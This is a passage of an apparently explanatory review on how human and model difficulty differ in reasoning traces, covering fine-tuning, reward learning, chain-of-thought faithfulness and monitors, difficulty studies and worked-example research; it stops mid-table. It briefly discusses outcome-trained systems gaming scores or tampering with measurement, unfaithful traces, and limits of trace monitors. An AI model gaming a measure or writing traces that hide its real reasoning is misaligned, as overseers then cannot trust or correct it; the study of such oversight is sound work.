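# Human and model difficulty in supervised reasoning traces, and the consequences for oversight

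## How models learn from written reasoning, and what overseers want from it

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between reading a problem and giving its answer. It may be four lines of arithmetic for a school word problem, or pages of attempts, dead ends and corrections for an olympiad problem. Models answer many hard questions better when they write a trace first, and developers now train models on traces as well as prompting for them. A person or a second model can also read a trace to check how the model reached its answer, and much work on AI oversight relies on such reading.

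Training and oversight may conflict when people write the traces that models learn from. People writing out a solution explain the steps other people find hard and skip the ones they find easy, but a model may fail at different steps. Human difficulty (people's success rates or ratings) and model difficulty (how often a given model's attempts succeed) are separate quantities, so a trace that suits people can be unsuitable for a model, and vice versa. Whether models learn best from traces that people cannot easily follow is an empirical question. If they do, better training would make oversight somewhat harder.

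### Copying a trace token by token

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Supervised fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on chosen examples, each made of a problem *x* and a target text *y*. In reasoning work the target is a trace followed by the answer, as Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, explain. Training lowers this loss, averaged over the examples:

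$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

The term inside the logarithm is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, assigns to the next target token given the problem and the target tokens before it. A token assigned probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one assigned 0.01 adds about 4.6.

In standard supervised fine-tuning, the training loss counts every token equally, whether it is part of the key substitution, the word "therefore" or a comma. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) describes this method as the case where every token's weight is 1. Yet *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) argues that only a small fraction of tokens determine whether a solution is correct. It tests this by replacing a token and checking whether the answer is still correct. Replacing "calculate"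 with "determine" does no harm, while other replacements make the answer wrong.

Although the loss weights every token equally, it raises a token's score in proportion to one minus the token's current probability. Tokens the model was already likely to write therefore have little effect, and unlikely tokens have the most. An unlikely token may carry an idea worth learning, but it may also be a human turn of phrase or the result of a reasoning step the model cannot make, and the loss does not distinguish between these cases. *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by reducing the weight on tokens the model has mastered and on tokens to which it gives very little probability.

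### Rewarding right answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no written solution, only a way to check the final answer. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program scores each one 1 or 0, and training makes the above-average attempts more likely. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) describes a widely used variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which each attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation (plus a tiny constant). If every attempt fails, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The chance that a group of *G* attempts contains both successes and failures is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where *p* is the model's success rate (*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). With eight attempts, that chance is about 99% for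 a problem the model solves half the time, under 8% for one it solves once in a hundred tries, and zero for one it never solves. Even a success gives only coarse guidance because every token in an attempt receives the same credit, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out.

Single-attempt accuracy hides the difference between a problem that a model rarely solves and one that it never solves. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled attempts is correct. The usual estimator comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021): sample *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and compute

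$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible draws of *k* attempts that contain no success. If a model gets 2 of 10 attempts right, its pass@1 is 0.2. Of the 252 ways to pick five attempts from the ten, 56 contain only failures, so its pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ gives 0.67, and on average it underestimates pass@5.

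### Who writes the traces

Training traces come from people, from stronger models or from the model being trained (the student). Human experts can solve problems that no model solves, but they are expensive. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, cite a cost of $1,000 or more for a single expert sample. Human-annotated reasoning is also text that the student would probably not have produced, as Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) observe in *Quiet-STaR*. A stronger model can write many traces cheaply, but its way of writing them may not suit the student either. Traces that the student writes itself are almost by definition in-distribution, meaning that the student already gives them fairly high probability, but it cannot write out a solution it does not have.

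*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Self-Taught Reasoner, an early answer to that trouble. The method starts with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and a set of problems with known answers but no written solutions. Its loop runs as follows.

1. Show the model a handful of worked examples (around ten) and have it write a trace and an answer for each problem.
2. Keep the traces that end in the right answer.
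3. For each problem it got wrong, put the right answer in the prompt as a hint and have the model try again. Keep the new trace if it now reaches that answer.
4. Delete the hint from the stored example, so that the trace reads as if the model had found it unaided.
5. Fine-tune the original model, rather than the latest version, on everything kept. Use the result to start again, and stop when accuracy levels off.

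Without the third step, the retry, the loop has the same limitation as reinforcement learning. The model learns only from problems it already solves, and stops improving when it solves no new ones. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the retry raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for the same model trained to give answers directly. It helped less on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7% and retried problems made up just 0.5% of the dataset.

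The filter checks only the final answer. A guess on a five-way question is right a fifth of the time, and when it is, the reasoning before it goes into the training set. The retry adds another risk, because a model that can see the answer can write reasoning to fit it. STaR gave only the final answer as a hint. Later methods show the student a whole solution, and the texts it then writes are called solution-guided traces.

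### A step that the reader is supposed to supply

Suppose a rectangle has an area of 84 and its length, *x*, exceeds its width by 5. A textbook might write x² − 5x − 84 = 0 and continue, "solving the quadratic, we obtain x = 12." A reader who knows the formula calculates the discriminant (361), takes its root (19), halves 5 + 19 and discards the negative solution, perhaps without noticing. Fine-tuning on this text trains the model to write "12" immediately after "we obtain x =". A standard language model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it has to do any work the text leaves out within that one prediction.

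Current models can manage this quadratic, but an olympiad proof may leave out far more work. Mendes and colleagues, who use nearly the same phrase as their example of a skipped step, say such omissions are partly why training directly on expert solutions harms models.

A problem's difficulty, measured by success rates, is distinct from the size of the steps in any particular written solution. In iGSM, a synthetic set of grade-school problems, each sentence of the reference solution computes one quantity, and problems get harder by needing more operations. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained a small model on problems of up to fifteen operations. It answered 98.8% correctly at fifteen operations and 58.0% at twenty-three, although the written steps were no larger. Some of that fall must come from the problems being longer than any in training.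 Step size can also change while the problem stays the same, as when a model described by Zelikman and colleagues solved a seven-step problem in a single step. Sorting a training set from easy to hard problems therefore does nothing about leaps within the solutions, and filling in those leaps does not change the problems.

### Why overseers wanted human-style traces

The case for human-style reasoning as a safety measure predates today's reasoning models. *The spectrum* (2022), by Ought, a research organisation working on AI-assisted reasoning, placed machine-learning systems on a line from outcome-based to process-based. Outcome-based systems learn from how well their final results score, while process-based systems work through steps that people understand and are supervised on those steps. Ought gave two arguments for process-based systems. First, long-range forecasts and policy decisions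 don't produce outcomes soon enough to train on, but people can judge the reasoning behind them now. Second, a system that never trains on an outcome measure has no incentive to game it, either by producing results that only score well or by tampering with the measurement.

On this view, fine-tuning on human-written solutions is a form of process supervision, and Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) treated it as one in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Working at DeepMind with a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, they compared imitation of human solutions with a version of the STaR loop that checked only final answers. The two methods had similar final-answer error rates, 22.3% and 23.5%. Among solutions with correct answers, however, human raters found at least one reasoning mistake in 11.4% of those from the model trained on human traces and 19.8%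 of those from the other. The raters disagreed often enough to make both figures rough, but the process argument predicts a difference in this direction, and the gap remained when a separate scoring model picked the best of 96 attempts (4.4% against 12.4%).

People can also supervise steps they did not write. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), labellers at OpenAI graded about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions. A scoring model trained on those grades was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained on final answers alone. On recent science and mathematics exams, it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the other model. The grades depended partly on what humans found difficult, because labellers were instructed to approve a step only if its computations were easy to verify. A correct leap that a labeller could not readily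 check therefore counted as a bad step.

The weak point of the programme is that computation nobody sees produces each written step, so supervising the text supervises the process only to the extent that the reasoning happens in the text. Ought conceded that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, and Uesato and colleagues warned that written traces need not represent a model's internal reasoning.

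### Four properties of a trace

A trace is valid if its steps are correct and follow from one another. An invalid trace can still reach the right answer. In a study by Uesato and colleagues, an outcome-trained model working out how many face masks a man uses in two days wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", but still multiplied by two and got the correct total. In iGSM, a program can check validity step by step because the problem generator records which quantities each step should use. Puduppully and colleagues trained only on valid traces, but 31.6% of the correct answers on their hardest problems still came with invalid traces. More than half of those invalid traces passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities, the sort of error a quick reader misses.

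Legibility is how easily a given reader, human or model, can follow a trace. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score it from 0 to 4 for a human reader, regardless of correctness. Confused reasoning in plain English can therefore score 4, while a flawless proof in a language the reader does not know scores 0. They separately score whether the trace contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer, judged by whether a person with the user's expertise would have to add any non-trivial step. By that standard, "solving the quadratic, we obtain" is complete for anyone who remembers school algebra, even if a model needs a lot of unwritten work to get through that step.

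Faithfulness is how well a trace reflects what produced the answer. If a model recalls the answer to a famous problem and then writes out a textbook derivation, the trace is valid and legible but unfaithful. A reader can't detect this from the trace alone. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, ask for evidence that the model's internal activity encodes the content of a step and that this encoding contributes causally to the output.

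Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a stated property of the model's behaviour from its trace, so it always depends on the monitor. In one experiment, Li and colleagues studied a model that looked for security flaws in code. Suppressing an internal signal tied to its written reasoning changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while suppressing random signals changed 5 to 11, which is modest causal evidence about faithfulness. A jury of three language models, given the reference answers, then graded the analyses. It matched the human grade 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have matched by always answering "correct". In their other experiment, a false expert endorsement pushed a model towards wrong answers, and a monitor correctly identified whether the model had been swayed in all 22 test cases. A rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's perfect score isn't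 evidence that the traces were faithful or that the monitor needed them.

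## How far human difficulty and model difficulty agree

If people and models struggled at the same points, a solution written for people would also explain what a model needs. Researchers have tested this mostly on whole problems, because exam boards and contest organisers already know how often people fail them. In most of the studies, human and model difficulty agree somewhat, with correlations of about 0.1 to 0.5. Many of these are rank correlations, which equal 1 when two orderings match exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

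### Measuring difficulty

The most direct measure of human difficulty is how often people fail. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) collects 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's college entrance exam, each with an error rate from a nationwide cohort of examinees. Most datasets lack these error rates and use ratings instead, such as a level from 1 to 5 chosen by whoever compiled the problems. Ratings seem to be a weaker measure. Cohort error rates accounted for 27% of the variation in average model accuracy between problems when models answered without reasoning, and 18% when they reasoned first. The points examiners assigned to the same problems accounted for only 15% and 5%.

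For models, researchers run one model many times on a problem, or many models once each, and count the successes. The count depends on who took the test, so a problem looks easier if strong models attempted it. Item response theory, which test designers use for exams, separates a question's difficulty from the ability of the test-takers. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, a test-taker of ability θ answers a question of difficulty *d* correctly with probability

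$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - d)}}$$

The chance of a correct answer is one half when the test-taker's ability equals the question's difficulty, and each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Software takes a table of right and wrong answers and finds the abilities and difficulties that fit it best. The test-takers can be people or models, and *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) estimates difficulties from repeated runs of language models.

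Suppose researchers fit the formula twice, once to people's answers and once to models' answers, and set the average ability in each group to zero. One question asks which drug treats a rare disorder. The other shows a street photograph and a map of a junction, and asks which way the camera was facing. The results might look like this:

| Question | Difficulty for people | Average person's chance | Difficulty for models | Average model's chance |
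|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug for a rare disorder | 1.5 | 18% | −2 | 88% |
| Camera direction | −1.5 | 82% | 1 | 27% |

A single Rasch fit to both groups could not represent this pair of questions. In the Rasch formula, a test-taker with higher ability has a better chance on every question, so the average model would have to beat the average person on both questions or on neither. To detect disagreement, researchers therefore need to estimate difficulty separately for each group and compare the two orderings.

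### Ratings of competition mathematics

In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 35 language models answer 2,000 hard mathematics questions already rated for difficulty on a scale from Art of Problem Solving, a community for competition mathematics. They averaged the models' accuracy at each rated level and found a rank correlation of −0.52 between rating and accuracy. Models tended to do worse on levels rated harder, but the two orderings were far from identical.

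The correlation of −0.5152 appears to rest on only ten data points, because its exact value is what ten difficulty levels would produce. With so few points, chance alone would give a correlation at least that strong about one time in eight. Across all 2,000 individual questions, the ratings and the models' error rates correlated at only 0.34, which is a better guide to how informative a rating is about a single problem. Low agreement may also partly reflect poor ratings, since they are judgements that dataset builders now often produce with a language model's help.

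Replacing raw error rates with Rasch difficulties left the correlation at 0.34. This is unsurprising, because when every test-taker answers every question, a question's Rasch difficulty depends only on how many of them got it right. Li, Xu and colleagues present two questions that were each solved by 13 of the 35 models but had fitted difficulties of 0.599 and 0.778. They attribute the gap to stronger models solving the first, but Rasch difficulty doesn't depend on which models solved a question. The gap more likely comes from the 400 simulated test-takers that the researchers added before fitting, or from noise in the fitting.

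Their rewording experiment is stronger evidence of a mismatch. They reworded some questions without changing the reasoning required, for example by restating a table-tennis puzzle in algebraic notation. Accuracy fell from 80% to 69% on easy questions and from 63% to 44% on hard ones. Nobody tested the reworded questions on people, so we can only assume that people would find them no harder than the originals. In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, Cui (2026) generated plain-language hypotheses about what makes questions hard for a pool of models, and found that editing questions to match a hypothesis moved their measured difficulty in the predicted direction.

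### Exams that real students took

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen et al., 2025) tested 21 models in two roles on four exams with difficulty data from students. As observers, the models saw each question with its answer and predicted how hard students would find it. As test-takers, they answered the questions, and the researchers used a Rasch model to estimate each question's difficulty from the results.

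The observers' predictions correlated only weakly with student difficulty. The average rank correlation was 0.28, ranging from 0.13 on medical licensing questions to 0.41 on SAT mathematics. Newer models were not reliably better. For example, GPT-5 averaged 0.34, against 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. Predictions clustered towards the easy end, so the models overestimated students. The models, especially the stronger ones, also agreed with one another more than with the students' results. Because they share much of their error, averaging their predictions can't be relied on to remove it.

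The test-taking results show where the two difficulties part:

| Exam | Rank correlation between student and model difficulty | All questions: share that over 90% of models solved | Hardest third for students: share that over 90% of models solved | Easiest third for students: share that most models failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% | 0.4% |
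| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% | 1.3% |

On the medical exam, nearly all models solved the questions students found hardest almost as often as they solved the rest. The low correlation between student and model difficulty is partly a ceiling effect, because questions that every model gets right don't differ in measured model difficulty. In reading and mathematics, student difficulty was a better guide to model difficulty.

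Many questions are hard for students and trivial for models, but very few are the reverse. For training traces, that would mean the model doesn't need much of the human explanation, which wastes text but may do little other harm. Omitting a step that people find obvious but the model can't do would be more damaging. There is little sign of this problem in these exams, but they are a weak test of it, since a question can be easy overall for a model and still contain a step that the model can't skip.

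The last column also counts only questions that most of the 21 models failed, so it misses easy questions that only a few models failed. Park and colleagues looked at each model separately. Among 204 problems that fewer than 60% of examinees got wrong, Qwen3-VL-32B solved 11 when answering directly but failed them when it reasoned first. Two other models did the same on 7 and 4 problems.

Models with similar scores can also benefit from reasoning on different problems. Park and colleagues measured the share of problems on which a model's error rate exceeded the examinees', and compared how much reasoning reduced that share among problems people find hard and among easy ones. The reduction was 24.3 percentage points larger on hard problems for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 4.0 points smaller for Claude Sonnet 4, which had comparable accuracy. An overseer who learned where one model fails could not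 assume that its successor fails on the same problems.

Other exam studies also find weak or moderate agreement. *GAOKAO-Eval* (2024) found little correlation between question difficulty and model scores on China's college entrance exam, and scores varied widely on questions of similar difficulty. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) reports low correlations between models' answer probabilities and human success rates on US school assessments. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reports higher correlations at best. Asking Gemma 4 31B which of two questions was harder gave rank correlations of 0.42 and 0.44 with real difficulty on two medical exams, while a measure of models' own uncertainty when answering gave 0.29 and 0.38. These are the best results among several models on the training questions,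 so they are probably optimistic, but they suggest that a model can judge what people find difficult more accurately than its own performance would indicate.

### Difficulty signals inside models

A model's internal activations contain more information about human difficulty than its stated predictions do. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) fitted linear probes to the activations of 60 models that had read a problem but not begun to answer. A linear probe is a simple formula, used here to predict a problem's difficulty label from activations. For problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, whose labels came from human results, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the labels. For GSM8K problems, whose labels came from other models' results, the best correlation was 0.58.

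They then followed one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, through reinforcement learning that raised its accuracy on a mathematics test from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. The probe for human difficulty stayed as accurate or improved, while the probe for model-derived difficulty lost up to half its accuracy in the early and middle layers. After controlling for the general trend over training, checkpoints with a stronger human-difficulty signal scored higher on the test, and those with a stronger model-derived signal scored slightly lower.

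A model can carry a signal for human difficulty without finding the same problems hard. Topic and wording may show that a question comes from a contest for older students, even if the model solves it easily. The signal for model difficulty could have fallen because its labels were based on what other models had found hard, and they matched the model less well as it changed during training. Difficulty labels taken from one set of models may soon become inaccurate for another.

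The human and model-derived labels belong to different problem sets, so the gap between 0.88 and 0.58 may come from the problems as much as from the labels. The researchers also tracked training mainly on one model and did not repeat it with different random seeds. In a separate test, pushing that model's activations in the "easy" direction shortened its answers and improved its accuracy, partly by stopping it from repeating the same word until it reached its output limit. The direction therefore affects the model's behaviour, but not necessarily because it represents difficulty.

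### Whether models write more where people struggle

Trace length offers another comparison, since people usually spend longer on problems they find hard. In the Korean exam data, the length of models' reasoning output correlated with examinees' error rates at 0.59, with about 102 more tokens for each extra percentage point of human error. However, reasoning improved accuracy most on moderately hard problems.

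Fine-tuning can produce models whose trace length hardly varies. *m2sv* (Shin, Buriek and Molybog, 2026) uses the task in the second row of the worked example, in which a model compares a map with a street photograph to pick the camera's direction. It measures human difficulty by the median time people took on each of 200 items. Gemini 3 Pro wrote longer traces on items that took people longer. Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned on about 4,400 traces, wrote short traces of nearly constant length, and later reinforcement learning did not change that. Its accuracy still rose from 34.3% to 39.8% with fine-tuning and then to 43.9% with reinforcement learning.

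This is limited evidence about human-written reasoning because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the training traces. The original Qwen model's traces also showed no consistent relation to human difficulty, so the training shortened them but had no clear pattern to remove. The result does show that training can determine the length of a model's traces, in which case a short trace doesn't indicate that the problem was easy for the model.

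The same benchmark has a case closer to the reverse mismatch. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 59% when three roads met at nearly even angles and 73% at junctions with a clear through-road, though people took about 15 seconds on both. Yet models also did worst on the items that took people longest, with Gemini's accuracy falling from 82% on the quickest items to 50% on the slowest. The time people took therefore predicted much of the model's difficulty, but not the part due to the nearly even angles.

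The content of a trace can reveal more than its length does. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Episodes in LLM Reasoning Traces Enable Interpretable Human Item Difficulty Prediction*, present Epi2Diff, a method that labels each sentence of a model's trace as one of eight activities, including reading, planning, carrying out a step and verifying. It then counts how much text each activity takes and how often one activity follows another. A classifier trained on human difficulty labels uses these counts, the trace's length and a numerical summary of the question's text to sort questions by difficulty.

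On SAT mathematics, with three difficulty levels, the method was right 73.0% of the time, compared with 60.9% using the question's text alone and 55.3% using trace length alone. Traces for harder questions had more text carrying out steps and more movement between analysis and execution. On the medical exam, the full method explained only 12% of the variation in difficulty. Mathematical problems that are hard for people seem to require more work from models too, even when the models succeed, which counts against a complete mismatch. But the classifier had to learn the relation from human data, and Wang and colleagues treat the traces as proxies for human thinking rather than observations of it.

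### Supervising problems that are too hard to label

Human supervisors may be unable to label the hardest problems at all. Hase and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, asked how much is lost by training on easier ones. They compared three versions of a model on hard test questions: one trained on easy data, one trained on hard data and one with no extra training. The share of the possible gain that easy data achieved is the supervision gap recovered:

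$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

If a model scores 50% untrained, 60% after training on hard data and 58% after training on easy data, then easy data recovers 80% of the gain from hard data. Across four sets of questions, including GSM8K, this share was usually between 70% and 100%. Easy data could even do better than hard data when supervisors could collect more of it or label it more accurately. The benefit may decline when the gap between training and test difficulty is large enough, which matters most for overseeing models that exceed their supervisors. The recovered share can also be high when the gain itself is small, if training on hard data adds little.

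Later in 2024, *Guiding Through Complexity*, by Xuan He, Da Yin and Nanyun Peng, examined supervisors who can't reliably solve the target problems. It compared training on error-prone solutions to whole hard problems against training on correct solutions to easier subtasks. The whole solutions could train a better model even when 90% of them ended in a wrong answer. The severity of the mistakes mattered more than the number of wrong answers. When training sets had equally many wrong answers but different rates of wrong steps, the resulting models' accuracy on a standard mathematics test differed by 30%. Adding subtask solutions to the whole ones helped further.

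Both results suggest that supervisors can help with problems they can't solve themselves. Difficulty also made little difference in an experiment where a model was fine-tuned on only fifty solutions. Neither result removes the mismatch between human and model difficulty, because a person who splits a problem into subtasks still decides which parts are small enough not to split further.

### Choosing which steps to check

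An overseer with limited time will tend to check the problems that look hard. Suppose they can check a third of a set of problems and pick those that people find hardest. If human and model difficulty have a rank correlation of 0.34, as in the competition problems, and follow a bivariate normal distribution, the overseer would miss slightly more than half of the third that models find hardest. Random choice would miss two thirds of them, so human difficulty is still worth using.

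A model's own difficulty ratings are not much better. In the study by Li, Chen and colleagues, models rated a question they got wrong as harder than one they got right only 56% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. Running the model again is more informative. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) used DeepSeek-R1's other attempts at a problem, usually just one, to predict whether a given attempt would succeed. This method ranked a successful attempt above a failed one with probability 0.87, without using the text of the question or the trace. But scoring the other attempts requires known answers, which an overseer of new research or policy advice won't have.

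None of these studies measured human and model difficulty step by step, so their results for whole problems are only indirect evidence of what happens within a trace. A trace can go wrong where a reader sees nothing difficult, as when the small model trained on iGSM did its arithmetic correctly on the wrong quantities. Overseers could check some steps at random, including ones that look easy, and use the errors they find to decide where to look next.

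## What classroom experiments found about worked examples

A teacher writing out a solution has to guess which steps students need, and students in the same class may need different ones. Educational psychologists have studied this problem since the 1980s by varying how much of a solution learners see and then testing them. Their findings suggest which training traces might suit a weak or a strong model, although the main explanation for these findings depends on how human memory works.

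### The worked-example effect

A worked example gives a problem, the steps of its solution and the answer. *Learning from Examples*, a research review by Atkinson, Derry and colleagues (2000), uses one about a box of three red balls and two white ones. The problem is to find the chance of drawing a red ball first and a white ball second, without putting the first one back.

1. Three of the five balls are red, so the chance of red on the first draw is 3/5.
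2. Four balls remain and two of them are white, so the chance of white on the second draw is 2/4.
3. The chance of both is 3/5 × 2/4 = 6/20, or 3/10.

John Sweller and his colleagues found that students did better on later problems if their practice included worked examples, a benefit psychologists call the worked-example effect. Students who had seen examples often used more efficient strategies and seemed to notice how the problems were structured, while those who only solved problems tended to rely on trial and error. When the experiments began, many educators thought that students learned to solve problems mainly by solving a lot of them.

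The students in the example groups also solved problems, usually one after each example. Renkl, Atkinson and Maier (2000), in *From Studying Examples to Solving Problems*, note that these experiments support mixing examples with practice over practice alone, but don't show that reading solutions is enough. The order of examples and problems also matters. In a 1993 experiment by Trafton and Reiser, some students solved a similar problem after each of six examples, while others saw all six examples before solving any problems. Students who alternated were faster and more accurate on the final test.

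### Why examples help beginners

Cognitive load theory attributes the effect to the limits of working memory, which can process only a few pieces of information at once. Long-term memory stores knowledge in organised patterns called schemas, and a familiar schema takes up only one place in working memory. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* gives the example of 25 × 25 × 4, which is much easier for someone who already knows that 25 × 4 is 100.

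Cognitive load theory divides the demands on working memory into two kinds. Intrinsic load comes from understanding the material, such as seeing why the second fraction in the ball problem has a denominator of 4. Extraneous load comes from effort that doesn't help the learner understand the material. A beginner who gets the ball problem without a solution may try adding the fractions, then multiplying them, then wonder whether to count the first ball again. A worked example removes the need for this search, which can leave too little working memory for learning the general method.

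Tarmizi and Sweller found in 1988 that a badly arranged example loses its advantage, as it should if this account is right. They gave students geometry examples with the explanation printed apart from the diagram, so that readers had to match each sentence to a line or angle. These students did no better than students who had solved problems instead, and were slower on the final test. When the researchers moved the explanations into the diagram, the examples helped again.

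However, the theory can be hard to refute. Whether an explanation counts as useful or extraneous depends on what the learner already knows, so researchers could classify it after seeing the results. To test the theory fairly, researchers have to measure or set learners' knowledge before the lesson and predict who will benefit.

### When explanation stops helping

A learner who already knows that four balls remain after the first draw gains nothing from being told, but still spends effort reading the sentence and checking it against their own thinking. Cognitive load theory therefore predicts that support which helps beginners can slow down people who know more. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect, though "expertise" here means only knowing more about the task than other learners.

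Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues (2001), in *When Problem Solving Is Superior to Studying Worked Examples*, observed such a reversal during training. They taught mechanical trade apprentices about relay circuits and how to program them. Some studied a series of worked examples, while others solved problems. At first, when the apprentices were inexperienced, those who studied examples did better on later tests and reported less mental load. As they gained experience, the examples became redundant and solving problems worked better. The researchers saw this change over a long period of training, rather than only comparing beginners with people who already knew the subject.

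Experts may also find it hard to ignore explanations they don't need. In a 2010 experiment by Oksa, Kalyuga and Chandler, people read extracts from Shakespeare with or without a modern English translation and notes beside each line. Novices learned more with the notes, but Shakespeare experts learned more without them. Experts who had the notes reported a higher mental load because they kept checking the notes against their own interpretations.

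Reisslein, Atkinson and colleagues (2006), in *Encountering the expertise reversal effect with a computer-based environment*, tested 185 engineering students who were learning to calculate the resistance of electrical circuits. Using a test from the week before, the researchers divided the students into a low-knowledge group, averaging 4.5 out of 12, and a high-knowledge group, averaging 9.8. They then randomly assigned students within each group to one of three lessons. The first presented an example followed by a similar problem, the second presented the problem before the example, and the third gradually removed steps from the examples. Students had to supply 12 of the 24 solution steps in every lesson, so the lessons differed in arrangement rather than in the total amount of help.

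The final test had near-transfer problems, which needed the same steps as the lesson but had new stories and numbers, and far-transfer problems, which needed the same principles in a different sequence. Average scores out of 12 were as follows:

| Lesson | Near transfer, low knowledge | Near transfer, high knowledge | Far transfer, low knowledge | Far transfer, high knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
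| Example, then problem | 11.52 | 11.25 | 5.64 | 9.21 |
| Problem, then example | 10.76 | 11.84 | 5.10 | 8.63 |
| Gradual removal of steps | 10.93 | 11.67 | 3.70 | 7.97 |

On near transfer, low-knowledge students did best when the example came first, and high-knowledge students did best when the problem came first. This difference in pattern between the groups was statistically significant, but scores were so close to the maximum that the lessons had little room to differ. Neither group's advantage for its better order is significant on its own when calculated from the published averages and spreads. On far transfer, both groups scored highest when the example came first, although the differences between lessons were not significant.

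The students in the high-knowledge group may also have differed from the others in ability or interest. *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) avoids this problem by creating the difference in knowledge experimentally. Its 93 students read an introduction to statistical data analysis, and a random half received a version with additional examples and illustrations. They then used a computer program with or without explanations. A reversal appeared on the transfer test but not on the memory test. The "experts" had only read a better introduction, so this suggests that even small differences in knowledge can affect how useful an explanation is.

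### The average effect across studies

*A cornerstone of adaptivity* (Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, 2025) combined 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a summary for teachers from Learning and the Brain, reports the main averages as *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. Learners with little prior knowledge learned more with high support (*d* = 0.505), while those with more knowledge learned more with low support (*d* = −0.428).

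If scores follow a normal distribution, the average beginner with high support would outscore about 69% of beginners with low support, while the average knowledgeable learner with low support would outscore about 67% of knowledgeable learners with high support. These differences are moderate, and many learners would not fit the pattern. The studies averaged about 100 participants, or 25 per group if a study compared two levels of knowledge and two levels of support, so a single experiment can easily miss or exaggerate an effect of this size.

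The reversal was stronger among older students and strongest in higher education, though few studies covered primary schools. It was weaker in languages and the humanities. Teachers can't use the averages to decide when to remove support, because knowledge and support both vary by degree, and a "high-knowledge" learner in one study might count as a beginner in another. According to the Chartered College of Teaching's article, support that helps beginners often does no harm to more advanced learners, especially when the two groups' knowledge is similar.

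Besides overload, another cause may be that close guidance makes knowledgeable learners feel less in control and therefore less motivated, an explanation that Learning and the Brain reports from the meta-analysis. A study of university students' learning journals fits this explanation. Written prompts helped at the start of the semester, but by the second half they made no difference to learning, and students who received them were less motivated and put in less effort.

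Nor does the reversal mean that people who know more generally learn less. Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues (2021), in *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning*, combined 8,776 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.53 between knowledge before and after learning. That figure shows mostly that people who start ahead tend to stay ahead. To measure learning itself, they used the normalised gain:

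$$\text{NG} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score before}}$$

Prior knowledge had an average correlation of only −0.06 with normalised gain, but the researchers expected 95% of such correlations to fall between −0.69 and 0.62. Prior knowledge can evidently help or hinder learning, depending on the circumstances. The choice of measure also matters. A learner who improves from 0% to 50% has the same normalised gain as one who improves from 80% to 90%, because both made half of the improvement available to them. Anyone comparing how much weak and strong models improve with training must also choose a measure.

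### Removing steps gradually

If beginners need examples and advanced learners need practice, a course has to move from one to the other. Alternating examples and problems makes the change abruptly, because the learner sees a complete solution and then has to produce one. Fading makes it gradually, by leaving more and more steps for the learner to fill in. With four problems like the one about the balls, each with its own story and numbers, the learner would supply these steps:

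| Problem | Backward fading | Forward fading | Example–problem pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | none |
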